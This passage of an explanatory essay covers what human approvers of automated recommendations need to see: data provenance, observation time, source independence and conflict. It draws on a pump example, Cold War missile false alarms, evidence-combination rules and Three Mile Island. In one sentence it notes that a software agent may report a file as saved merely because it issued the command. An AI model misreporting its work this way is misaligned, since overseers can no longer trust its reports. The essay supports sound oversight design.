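# What people need to see before approving an automated recommendation: sources, data age and conflicting evidence

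## What a person approving an automated recommendation has to judge

Many automated systems use data to recommend an action, which a person then accepts or refuses. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients who may be getting worse, police forces to suggest whose face appears in a photograph, armed forces to propose targets, and factories to plan repairs. This arrangement is called "decision support", "human in the loop" or "human oversight", among other names. The *approver* is the person who must consent before anyone acts on the recommendation.

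Approval is worth something only if the approver can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from work by Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. An approver who meets the other three conditions still cannot judge a recommendation without the relevant information.

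### A pump shutdown, step by step

In an invented but ordinary example, a chemical plant has a cooling-water pump with a vibration sensor on its bearing housing, and a maintenance system processes the readings. At 14:40 the shift supervisor, who is the approver, sees one line on the screen, "Shut down pump 3: bearing failure likely (93%)", above "approve" and "refuse" buttons. Information about the bearing passes through a measurement, a stored record, a model and a recommendation before it reaches the supervisor, and some of it can be lost at each stage.

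The sensor measures how fast the housing vibrates at the spot where it is mounted, say 9 millimetres per second. A worn bearing or a loose mounting bolt can raise that number, but the sensor sends only the number, not the cause. The *observation time* is when the sensor took the measurement, not when a program processed, sent or displayed the result. *Data age* is the time between the observation and the decision.

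Errors in observation time arise most easily in the stored record. Plants often exchange readings under OPC UA, a data standard maintained by an industry body, the OPC Foundation. The Foundation's *7.11 DataValue* attaches two timestamps to each value. The source timestamp comes from the device and should show when the value last changed. The server timestamp shows when the server received the value or "knew it to be accurate". In the standard's example, a device checks its reading every half second, has a good connection, and last sent an update three minutes ago. The server still refreshes its own timestamp every half second, because it treats silence from a connected device as "no change".

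That rule is sensible as long as the device is really checking, but neither the server timestamp nor the source timestamp is strictly the time of observation. Suppose the pump's sensor froze at 14:02 while its communications kept working. At 14:40 the server timestamp would be at most a second old, but the data would be 38 minutes old. The source timestamp of 14:02 would hint at the fault but not prove it, since a healthy sensor on a steadily running pump could have the same one.

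Further conversions can make a reading's age even harder to determine. MathWorks, whose software reads industrial data, documents a "deadband" setting that leaves the stored copy of a reading unchanged until the device's value has moved by more than a set percentage. The OPC Foundation's *A.4.3.4 Timestamp* describes a component that passes values to older programs with the source timestamp if there is one and the server timestamp otherwise. The receiving program gets a time with no indication of which clock it came from. For archived data, the OPC Foundation's *4.5 Timestamps* allows a reply to include the source time, the server time or both. The person who wrote the maintenance model's archive query years ago may therefore have determined whether the supervisor can find out how old her reading is.

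The record also carries a status of good, uncertain or bad. Under the same standard, a server that does not support status information must return "good". A "good" status can therefore mean either that something checked the value or that nothing ever checks it. Nobody has broken a rule at any of these points. The supervisor could work out what happened from the data's *provenance*, the record of where it came from and what was done to it before it reached the approver. W3C's *PROV-DM*, a web standard for recording provenance, defines the term more broadly as information about the things, activities and people involved in producing data, used to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness.

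The model combines the vibration figure with a bearing temperature and the pump's running hours, and recommends a shutdown, which depends on a standby pump being able to take over. If an operator started the standby this afternoon and watched the pressure rise, its availability is a *verified condition*, a fact that someone checked by observation for this decision. If the model read "available" in last month's maintenance table, the pump's availability is an *assumed condition*, a fact that the recommendation needs but that a person or program inferred, inherited or took as a default. The screen shows the same line in either case. If the temperature reading is absent, a program may insert a typical value so that the calculation can run, and the screen doesn't show that difference either. The absent reading is *missing evidence*, information that would bear on the decision but that nobody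 obtained, had available or looked for. An oil sample that nobody took is also missing evidence.

High vibration and high temperature together are strong evidence of a failing bearing only if the two readings are *independent sources*, meaning that their errors have no common cause. If both signals run through a single faulty transmitter, the same defect raises both readings, and their agreement adds almost no evidence. A mechanic's handheld meter does not depend on that transmitter. If it shows vibration of 3 millimetres per second where the screen shows 9, there may be a *source conflict*, which exists when two or more sources give statements that cannot all be true. But both readings can be true if the screen's was taken at 14:02 and the mechanic's at 14:35, so the supervisor needs the observation times to tell whether the sources conflict.

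The system then reduces all this to one line and a percentage. The 93% is a *confidence score*, a number or grade that estimates how likely the system's output is to be right. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists displaying such scores as a feature of good oversight, along with evidence that every decision can be traced to its grounds. A score is useful to the extent that it has *calibration*, meaning that the stated confidence matches the share of cases in which the system is right. Of a hundred warnings at 93%, about 93 should involve a failing bearing. But good calibration over a hundred warnings does not show whether today's sensor has frozen. The missile warnings of 1979 to 1983 showed, in far more dangerous circumstances, that a high rating settles little when another source contradicts it.

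When the supervisor presses "approve", the log stores her name and the time, but probably not what she looked at. Someone who reads the log next year may well take her approval as evidence that a person checked the bearing.

### Is it true, does it follow, and is it acceptable?

The single button hides three questions. Is the input true now? Does the recommendation follow from it? Is the action acceptable?

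A person approving a recommendation to stop a pump has to judge the reading, the model's interpretation of it and the proposed action separately, because one can be right when another is wrong. The reading may be 38 minutes old and wrong. If the reading is right, the model may still treat normal vibration in a large pump as a fault because it was built on data from smaller ones. Even if the bearing really is failing, stopping the pump may be a mistake, because it cools a vessel in the middle of a batch and the standby pump is disassembled in the workshop. Two hours without cooling could ruin the vessel, a greater loss than the bearing that might fail if the pump ran for that long.

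Different people are well placed to judge different parts of a recommendation. A mechanic can inspect the pump, an engineer may know what data the model was trained on, and the supervisor knows the production schedule. The supervisor is likely to be the approver because she understands the consequences, but her approval is also taken as a judgment on the pump and the model. The confidence score does not fill this gap, because the model computes it from the reading as received and does not factor in the consequences of losing cooling.

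### Automation bias

Even an approver with good information may not use it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice (the supervisor stops a healthy pump), and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the system did not flag (the bearing seizes without a warning on the screen). *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature by Parasuraman and Manzey, found the bias in both novices and experts, and in both individuals and teams. It concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

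*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside an AI suggestion that was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These readers could check the suggestion against the mammogram, while the pump supervisor has only a sentence to judge from.

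An approver can check a recommendation by redoing the task, or by inspecting the evidence and the steps that led from it to the conclusion. If she sees only the conclusion, she can do neither. She can only compare it with her expectations, such as whether this pump usually gives trouble or whether the system has been right lately. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that an operator who cannot follow the computer's working in real time can only judge whether its decisions seem "acceptable", and so has "an impossible task".

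The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can increase it otherwise. A paragraph about why bearings fail would make the pump recommendation more persuasive, but the time of the last real measurement would make it easier to check.

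General suspicion doesn't help either, because a supervisor who refuses every recommended shutdown has checked no more than one who approves them all. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public, all of whom received computer advice after making their own identification. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it provides little evidence about problems that nobody flags.

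The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that high-risk systems reach their users in a form that lets overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the output. Awareness seems a weak remedy if instructions do not prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related objection that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes.

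Better information may not be enough on its own. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that set out a software agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. This is one reason to consider a *hold*, which is a rule or control that blocks approval until someone has made a specified check. For the pump, the approve button could stay locked until an operator enters a fresh pressure reading from the standby.

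### Green's objection to relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and related documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while most of the evidence suggests that they cannot do so reliably. People struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, and their overrides often make outcomes worse. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its quality. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and shift blame onto front-line workers. Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing,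 with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using it.

Later evidence partly supports Green. The EDPS reports a European Commission study in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's. However, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that much of the empirical work on oversight consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Green also treats the upper limit of human oversight as an open question. His main examples come from courts, policing and child welfare, where the algorithm often predicts what a person will do and a reviewer can't check the answer directly, as someone could by inspecting a pump. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that successful error detection depends partly on whether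 the errors are detectable at all. That depends heavily on what the approver gets to see.

### Six things to look for

The pump example yields six items that an approver needs in any such decision.

| Look for | What the supervisor would ask |
|---|---|
| Origin | Which sensor produced the reading, and what did each program do to it afterwards? |
| Observation time | When did the sensor last measure the housing, whatever time the display carries? |
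| Independence | Could one fault raise both the vibration and the temperature? |
| Verified or assumed status | Did anyone run the standby pump today, or does a table list it as available? |
| Missing evidence | Which readings are absent, did the model fill them in, and did anyone inspect the bearing? |
| Conflict | Does any other reading, record or person contradict the recommendation? |

US intelligence agencies have had to meet similar demands for years. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to describe their sources, including the "age and continued currency of information", to separate information from assumptions, to address gaps and to acknowledge contrary evidence. It also forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. According to the National Intelligence University, combining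 the two had confused senior readers. The directive has no separate requirement on whether sources are independent, although mistaking several reports from one informant for independent evidence is a well-known error. Fitting all six items on a screen that someone can read in a hurry is a separate design problem.

In some of the most instructive failures, people acted on a lamp in a control room, a weather display in a cockpit or an old file on a building without seeing exactly what had been observed, or how recently. None of these cases involved software that makes recommendations, but such software draws on the same kinds of instruments and files. If a file is ten years out of date, a recommendation based on it is too, and the approver sees only that the recommendation arrived this morning.

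## Missile warnings, 1979 to 1983: why a high confidence rating cannot settle a conflict

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each built a warning system that turned sensor readings into a count of incoming missiles. Officers then had a few minutes to decide whether to believe the count, a judgement similar to approving an automated recommendation. American readings went to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers sent their results to three other command posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, an alternate centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers.

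The American missile warning system raised several serious false alarms in 1979 and 1980, and the Soviet system raised a famous one in 1983. Each time, one source indicated missiles and another showed none. Some of the alarms carried a high confidence rating, but the rating did not help the officers decide which source to believe.

### Heat and radar

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), explains the cross-check that American crews relied on. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. Minutes later, ground radars detect radio waves reflected off the missile. The senators called this "dual phenomenology" because the two sensors respond to different physical phenomena. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it does not produce the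 radar track of an object climbing into space. An old rocket stage falling out of orbit does produce a radar track, but no satellite will have detected a launch just before it. A single cause of this kind is therefore unlikely to cause false detections by both sensors at once.

The cross-check works only if the two signals reach the officer by separate routes, unlike the pump readings that shared a transmitter. The designers had partly allowed for this. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to all four command posts. NORAD, one of the four, also sent its own analysis to the other three, so SAC could compare that analysis with the direct data. Data from the other radars reached SAC only through NORAD.

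Crews had plenty of practice at dismissing false indications, because sensors sensitive enough to catch every launch also respond to other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground. In 1979 duty officers held 1,544 routine conference calls about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine calls and 69 about possible threats. If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have added the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

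At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon put Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, on a threat assessment call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told his superior that one of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer decided not to escalate because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. Hart and Goldwater attribute the alarm to a rocket body about to fall from low orbit.

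Odom added that a few weeks earlier another radar had reported a track, also with high confidence. He wrote that the report was accurate, because the radar was tracking a piece of decaying space debris. The rating expressed only confidence in the detection, while the officers needed to know whether the object was a missile. Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat its high confidence while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He could have connected the president at once, but he would have had "only the uncertain data on which no confident decision could have been ...".

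### November 1979: a test attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD showed a mass attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation that a test attack scenario had entered the live warning display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The satellites and radars were working normally, and the satellites had detected no launches and the radars no submarine-launched missiles. Brown was right to mention that the sensors were working, since a blank display from a broken sensor would not be evidence that there was no attack. By his account, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the mismatch within a minute because they had direct sensor data, and a conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes.

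*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's guide to the declassified papers, reports that ten fighters took off during the alarm. So did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though without the president. According to the guide, the scenario was software for testing NORAD's new computers, and it reached the live display in a way nobody could explain or reproduce. The guide rejects the common press account that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for it. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO.

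Testers design attack scenarios to look real, so the pattern on the screen gave operators little help in telling a test from an attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes the signatures as unmistakably those of an all-out strike, unlike the false warnings operators had seen before.

It is still unclear how calmly NORAD handled the alarm. According to another National Security Archive posting, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an "attack was underway". This is hard to reconcile with Brown's six-minute figure. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event to a president who needed reassurance, and he concluded that the system had worked.

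### June 1980: twos among the zeros

The next alarms, in May and June 1980, came from a faulty circuit in a device that assembled messages. NORAD continuously sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. Each message therefore showed both that the line worked and that no missiles were coming, much as the server in the pump example refreshed its timestamp to show both a live connection and an unchanged reading. The faulty circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

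Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the false alerts to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May 1980, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. Early on 3 June it showed 2 missiles, then 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose officers had no sign of a launch. In less than two minutes, SAC had ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after the first false display that morning, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and later 220 intercontinental missiles, all listed as having already landed. The alert lasted a little over half an hour.

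Hart and Goldwater found that the crews had three reasons for disbelief: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving significantly different counts. NORAD's officers also had no display of what their equipment was sending out. Data reached their screens by another route, so the screens stayed clear and the officers could truthfully report no missiles while their equipment was sending SAC a count of 200.

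The Pentagon's duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference to end the incident by telling everyone there was no threat. But under existing procedures, such a conference was itself a signal to prepare. People far from the sensors acted because the conference was taking place, and a flying command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was coming.

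On 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, the error recurred. A program installed to catch it failed to do so, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Investigators blamed a single chip, which GAO priced at 46 cents in 1985 testimony. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again in tests, and GAO's 1981 report also blamed insufficient software checks on outgoing warnings. A cheap part will eventually fail, and NORAD had no check that compared outgoing messages with the data that went into them.

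The repairs focused more on tracing where warnings came from than on the chip. NORAD got a display of its outgoing messages, along with programs that traced each message through its preparation. The messages used to check the lines got a new format, so a stray digit in them could no longer be mistaken for a missile count. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. According to a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980, in *3/6 June False Indications*), SAC was not to respond until it had either a medium or high confidence assessment from NORAD or direct sensor data. The full procedures are still secret, and the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), declassified in January 2025, leaves them out.

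Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, assured Carter that "human safeguards" would catch every false alert, however it arose. Governments still use similar language, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did in Lima in November 2024 when they affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. People had that control throughout June 1980, but they were protected by having sensor data to compare with the processed count. A promise of human control does not guarantee that anyone will have such data. Dismissing an alarm can also be a mistake. Hart and Goldwater, who thought the crews had done well, asked whether the same crews could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

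### September 1983: five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, was on duty when the satellite warning system reported an American missile launch and then four more. The system reportedly rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov judged it false. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that a real American attack would use a barrage of missiles to cripple the country, not five. He also distrusted the satellite technology, and the ground radars, which he thought more reliable, showed nothing unusual. An article in the AI Incident Database attributes the alarm to a satellite, Cosmos 1382, that had picked up sunlight reflected from cloud tops. Engineers later rewrote the program to filter out such reflections.

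This account depends heavily on what Petrov said afterwards, and it lacks the kind of official records that exist for the American cases. The radars could detect missiles only minutes after the satellites, once the missiles had risen above the horizon. At first, Petrov would have seen an empty radar screen whether or not there was an attack. The empty screen became evidence against an attack only as the minutes passed.

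Petrov's argument from the number of missiles depended on an assumption about American plans. That assumption happened to be sound, but the same argument would have misled the officers of November 1979, whose screens showed the kind of mass attack Petrov had learned to expect. The sensors were right in both cases.

### What an alarm is worth when attacks are rare

The numbers in this and the following calculations are illustrations, not estimates for any real system. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 100,000 on any occasion when an alarm might sound. The satellites detect every attack, but they also raise a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when there is no attack. A ground radar detects 95% of real launches by the time the officer looks at it. It also gives a false detection 1 time in 1,000, for reasons unrelated to the satellites' false alarms. Ten million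 occasions would divide as follows.

| | Attack under way | No attack | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occasions | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Satellite alarm | 100 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Satellite alarm, radar silent | 5 | about 9,990 | about 0.05% |
| Satellite alarm, radar confirms | 95 | about 10 | about 90% |

A manufacturer could fairly call this satellite system 99.9% accurate, even though 99 of every 100 of its alarms are false. The accuracy figure measures how often the system responds correctly when there is or isn't an attack. An officer needs to know how likely an attack is once the alarm has sounded, which also depends on how rare attacks are. Statisticians call the frequency of attacks the *base rate*.

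The same result follows from *odds*, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A report's *likelihood ratio* is the probability of getting that report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, the odds after a report equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. The satellite alarm has a ratio of 1 divided by 1/1,000, or 1,000, which raises the odds of an attack from about 1/100,000 to about 1/100. Radar silence occurs in 5% of attacks and nearly always when there is no attack, so its ratio is about 1/20, and the odds fall to about 1/2,000.

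Radar silence is much weaker evidence against an attack if the officer checks too early. Suppose the radar has only a 10% chance of having detected the missiles by then. Silence then occurs in 90% of attacks and its likelihood ratio is 0.9, so the chance of an attack falls only from 0.99% to 0.89%. The screen shows the same "radar: no detection" whether the officer checks early or late, so the officer also needs to know when the radar last observed the relevant piece of sky and whether a missile could have been there by then.

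The starting figure of 1 in 100,000 is the weakest part of the calculation, and it can't be worked out from records. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences on possibly threatening detections, none of which was an attack. Even if one in fifty such detections were a real attack, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 147. The record therefore suggests that attacks are not common among alarms, but it can't show how rare they are. That is a political judgement, and it changes from month to month. Chatham House describes distrust between the two governments in 1983 as among the highest of the period. If an officer in a crisis starts from 1 in 1,000, the same satellite alarm raises the chance of an attack to 50%, and the silent radar lowers it to about 5%. People who disagree about the starting figure can still agree that the radar's silence divides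 the odds of an attack by twenty.

A source could in principle be reliable enough to outweigh a radar that detects nothing. If the satellites gave a false alarm only once in ten million occasions, the chance of attack after an alarm would be about 99%, falling only to about 83% if radar detected nothing. But anyone claiming such a rate would have to count every way a false warning can reach the screen, including test software and faulty message equipment. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that its computers and communications sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of these errors until June 1980.

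### Three reports or one report three times

PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes the apparent attack of November 1979 showing up on screens at Cheyenne Mountain, the Pentagon and the alternate command centre in Maryland. Wright observes that this made it look like something other than a local glitch. That inference was natural and partly right, since the fault was not in any one post's screen. But the matching screens did not make a real attack more likely, because they all showed the output of one computer system.

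Suppose an officer gives a claim even odds, then receives three reports supporting it. Each has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning it is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false (for example, 80% versus 20%). If the reports are independent, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, and the claim is about 98.5% likely to be true. If two of the reports merely repeat the first, they add no evidence, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the claim is 80% likely to be true. The officer's screen would show three matching reports in both cases.

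Partial copying causes much of the same error. In the missile table, satellite and radar together gave a 90% chance of attack, assuming that their false alarms were unrelated. Suppose instead that a tenth of the satellite's false alarms come from something that also puts a false track on the radar display, such as a test program that feeds both. This adds about a thousand shared false alarms to the ten coincidences, and the chance of a real attack when both displays show one falls from about 90% to about 9%. The sensors are as good as before and most of their false alarms are still unrelated, but real attacks are even rarer than the false alarms with a common cause.

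Historians can make this mistake as easily as duty officers. Brown told Carter that the November alarm was dismissed in less than six minutes, and the State Department's *TNF* (1979), a cable to the US mission at NATO, gives the same figure. But Pentagon officials cleared the cable before it went out, and the figure very probably came from them, so the cable should hardly count as independent evidence against the eight-minute version.

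Copies of a message are useful for detecting transmission faults, because a difference between screens that should match means something went wrong on the way. In June 1980, SAC and the Pentagon received different numbers over circuits that should have carried identical ones, which suggested a fault in the transmission equipment before anyone had examined a chip. Matching copies show the officer that the message arrived intact, but a false message can arrive intact too.

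### When two good sources disagree

Suppose again that a claim starts at even odds. One source supports it with a likelihood ratio of 4, and an equally reliable and independent source denies it with a ratio of 1/4. The product is 1, so the claim stays at 50%.

An officer who sees only "50%" cannot tell whether two sources conflict or nobody has looked, and the two cases call for different next steps. If there is no evidence, any decent observation helps, so the officer might as well get the quickest. If there is a conflict, at least one source is wrong, or the two describe different moments or different objects. The officer should find out when each source made its observation, whether each was working, and what they have in common. A third report that passes through the same equipment as the first would be quick to get but almost worthless. In June 1980, the useful step was to telephone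 people whose screens got their data by another route. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski passed on to Carter a Defense Department summary describing a permanent secure telephone link between the centres, set up so that staff could overrule a false computer warning faster.

Some actions cannot wait until the conflict is settled. SAC started its engines while the evidence still conflicted. Hart and Goldwater thought this prudent, because the aircraft would have had very few minutes to escape a real attack and the crews could switch the engines off again. The same evidence would not justify launching missiles. An officer may not need to settle the conflict before taking a minor, reversible precaution, because even a low probability of attack can justify one. But the Pacific aircraft took off after the all-clear, which shows that somebody also has to call the precaution off.

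### Zadeh's two doctors

Some systems combine sources with a formal rule instead of leaving the conflict to a person. One such rule, published by the statistician Arthur Dempster in the 1960s, is central to the *theory of evidence* that Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s. Each source distributes a total weight of 1 over the possible answers and may leave some weight uncommitted. To combine two sources, the rule multiplies their weights for each pair of compatible answers, discards the incompatible pairs, and scales up the remaining products so that they add to 1.

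Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, criticised that last step in 1979 with an example about two doctors and one patient. The first doctor gives meningitis a weight of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The second gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and its two weights multiply to 0.0001. The rule discards the remaining 0.9999 as conflict and divides 0.0001 by itself. The result is a weight of 1, or certainty, for a brain tumour, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

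Defenders of the rule have answered that its result follows from the inputs. The first doctor ruled out concussion by giving it no weight, and the second ruled out meningitis in the same way. If both doctors are completely reliable, the tumour is the only diagnosis left and must be accepted, even if it seemed unlikely. Rolf Haenni made this argument in 2005 and said the fault lay in how the doctors were modelled. Ordinary probability would give the same answer if all three diagnoses started out equally likely and the doctors judged from independent evidence.

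The defence is mathematically sound, and it shows how much the result depends on the zeros. If each doctor gives the other's favourite diagnosis a weight of 0.001 instead of zero, taken from his own favourite, the combined weight on a tumour falls from 100% to about 5%, and meningitis and concussion rise to nearly 48% each. No doctor filling in a form would notice the difference between "impossible" and "one in a thousand", and a program that stores a blank as zero rules out a diagnosis without any doctor having decided to.

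Shafer's own remedy was *discounting*, which moves part of each source's weight to "don't know" in proportion to how often that source might be unreliable. With a 10% discount on both doctors, the rule gives about 47% each to meningitis and concussion, 1% to a tumour and 5% to "don't know". Ronald Yager and Philippe Smets changed the rule itself. Yager assigned the conflicting weight to "don't know", while Smets kept it visible as a sign that the true answer might not be on the list.

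These repairs all need information from outside the two opinions, either knowledge of how reliable the doctors are or a suspicion that the list of diagnoses is incomplete. The original inputs do contain one useful figure, the conflict of 0.9999, but the rule discards it just before producing its answer. An approver who saw only "brain tumour, 100%" would have no reason to hesitate, but she would probably ask for a scan if the screen also showed that the doctors had disagreed about almost everything.

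### Good calibration and a bad reading

As the pump example showed, people cannot tell from good calibration whether today's sensor has frozen. Counting cases shows how far off the score can be when it has.

Suppose a system scored 1,000 past warnings at 90% and 900 proved right, so the score was perfectly calibrated. In 980 of these cases the inputs were sound, and 898 of the warnings, or about 92%, were right. In the other 20 a sensor had frozen, and only 2 warnings, or 10%, were right. The system gave all 1,000 the same score because it could not distinguish a frozen reading from a live one. An approver who learns that today's sensor has frozen should use the 10% figure instead of the 90% score. More testing on past cases would only confirm that the 90% was correct on average.

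A system can include input quality in its score if it receives the observation times and a record of which readings are missing. Its designers can then test whether warnings based on stale data are wrong more often, and lower their scores accordingly. This is worth doing, and it would separate the 20 cases from the rest if the freeze showed in the data. It can't help with a failure that doesn't show in the data, or one with no example among the past cases, such as the scenario that reached NORAD's live display in 1979.

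Another problem with missile warning is that engineers could count false alarms but had no real nuclear attacks on which to test the system. A "high confidence" rating could summarise a sensor's performance on test launches and space debris, and perhaps an expert's opinion, but nobody could check it against a record of correctly identified attacks. Systems that predict other rare disasters, such as dam collapses, have a milder form of this problem.

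### What scores are good for

Confidence scores help people decide where to look first. American duty officers held 1,622 conferences in 1979 and could not have woken the chairman of the Joint Chiefs for each one, so they had to grade detections somehow. A hospital with a thousand scans and three radiologists, or a plant with a hundred pumps and two mechanics, is in a similar position.

A score can be useful for ranking cases even when it is badly calibrated, because ranking only requires more urgent cases to score higher than less urgent ones. If a program halves every score, the numbers become wrong but the order stays the same. An operator can therefore use a score to choose which pump to inspect first, even if it is a poor guide to whether to shut that pump down. A sudden change in the scores can also reveal a fault. If a system that normally scores a few warnings a week above 90% produces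 fifty such warnings in one morning, the most likely explanation is usually a change in the data.

People can also use scores to choose which recommendations to review, typically those with low confidence. This catches cases the system rated as uncertain but misses errors it rated with high confidence. It would have passed all 20 frozen-sensor warnings, since each scored 90%. A better rule sends a case for review if its score is low or if an input is old, missing or in conflict with another source. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the high-scoring cases, because the other conditions will not catch a fault that nobody has thought of.

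## A valve light and a weather radar: displays that misstated what was measured and when

A rule that sends a case for review when an input is old or missing works only if someone can tell that it is old or missing. Two kinds of display have misled their users while working as designed. In a reactor control room in 1979, operators thought a lamp showed a valve's position, although the lamp was not connected to anything that detected it. Pilots of small aircraft have mistaken the age printed beside a radar image for the age of the weather it showed.

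### A lamp wired to the command

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, kept the water around its reactor core at a pressure too high for it to boil. A tank called the pressuriser controlled that pressure, and a relief valve on top of the tank let out steam if the pressure rose too far. An electric current opened the valve. When the pressure fell, the controls cut the current, which was supposed to close the valve.

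At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Within about ten seconds, less heat left the reactor, its pressure rose, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down. A few seconds later the pressure had fallen far enough for the controls to cut the current to the valve. This turned off the lamp on the control panel, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. It had stuck open, and remained so for two hours and 22 minutes. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that some 32,000 gallons of cooling water, over a third of the reactor system's capacity, escaped through the valve in the first 100 minutes. Part of the core later melted.

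The lamp showed the valve's *commanded state*, the position the controls had signalled it to take. The operators needed its *measured state*, the position indicated by a sensor at the valve or in the pipe beyond it. Suppose such a valve sticks open once in every fifty times the controls try to close it. The lamp goes dark whether or not the valve closes, so its likelihood ratio is 1. An operator who thought there was a 2% chance of a stuck valve before looking at the lamp should still think so afterwards. The lamp did provide evidence about the electrical circuit.

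The lamp was itself a safety improvement. According to the Kemeny commission, the plant installed it after the valve had stuck open the year before, when the control room had no indicator for the valve. The lamp was evidently meant to show whether the valve was shut, but it showed only whether the signal to close it had been sent. The valve normally closed when signaled, so routine operation would not have revealed the difference. A software agent makes the same mistake when it reports a file as saved because it issued the "save" command.

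### Rising water and falling pressure

The operators also watched two gauges that seemed to contradict each other. The rising water level in the pressuriser suggested that the reactor had too much water, while the falling pressure suggested that it was losing water.

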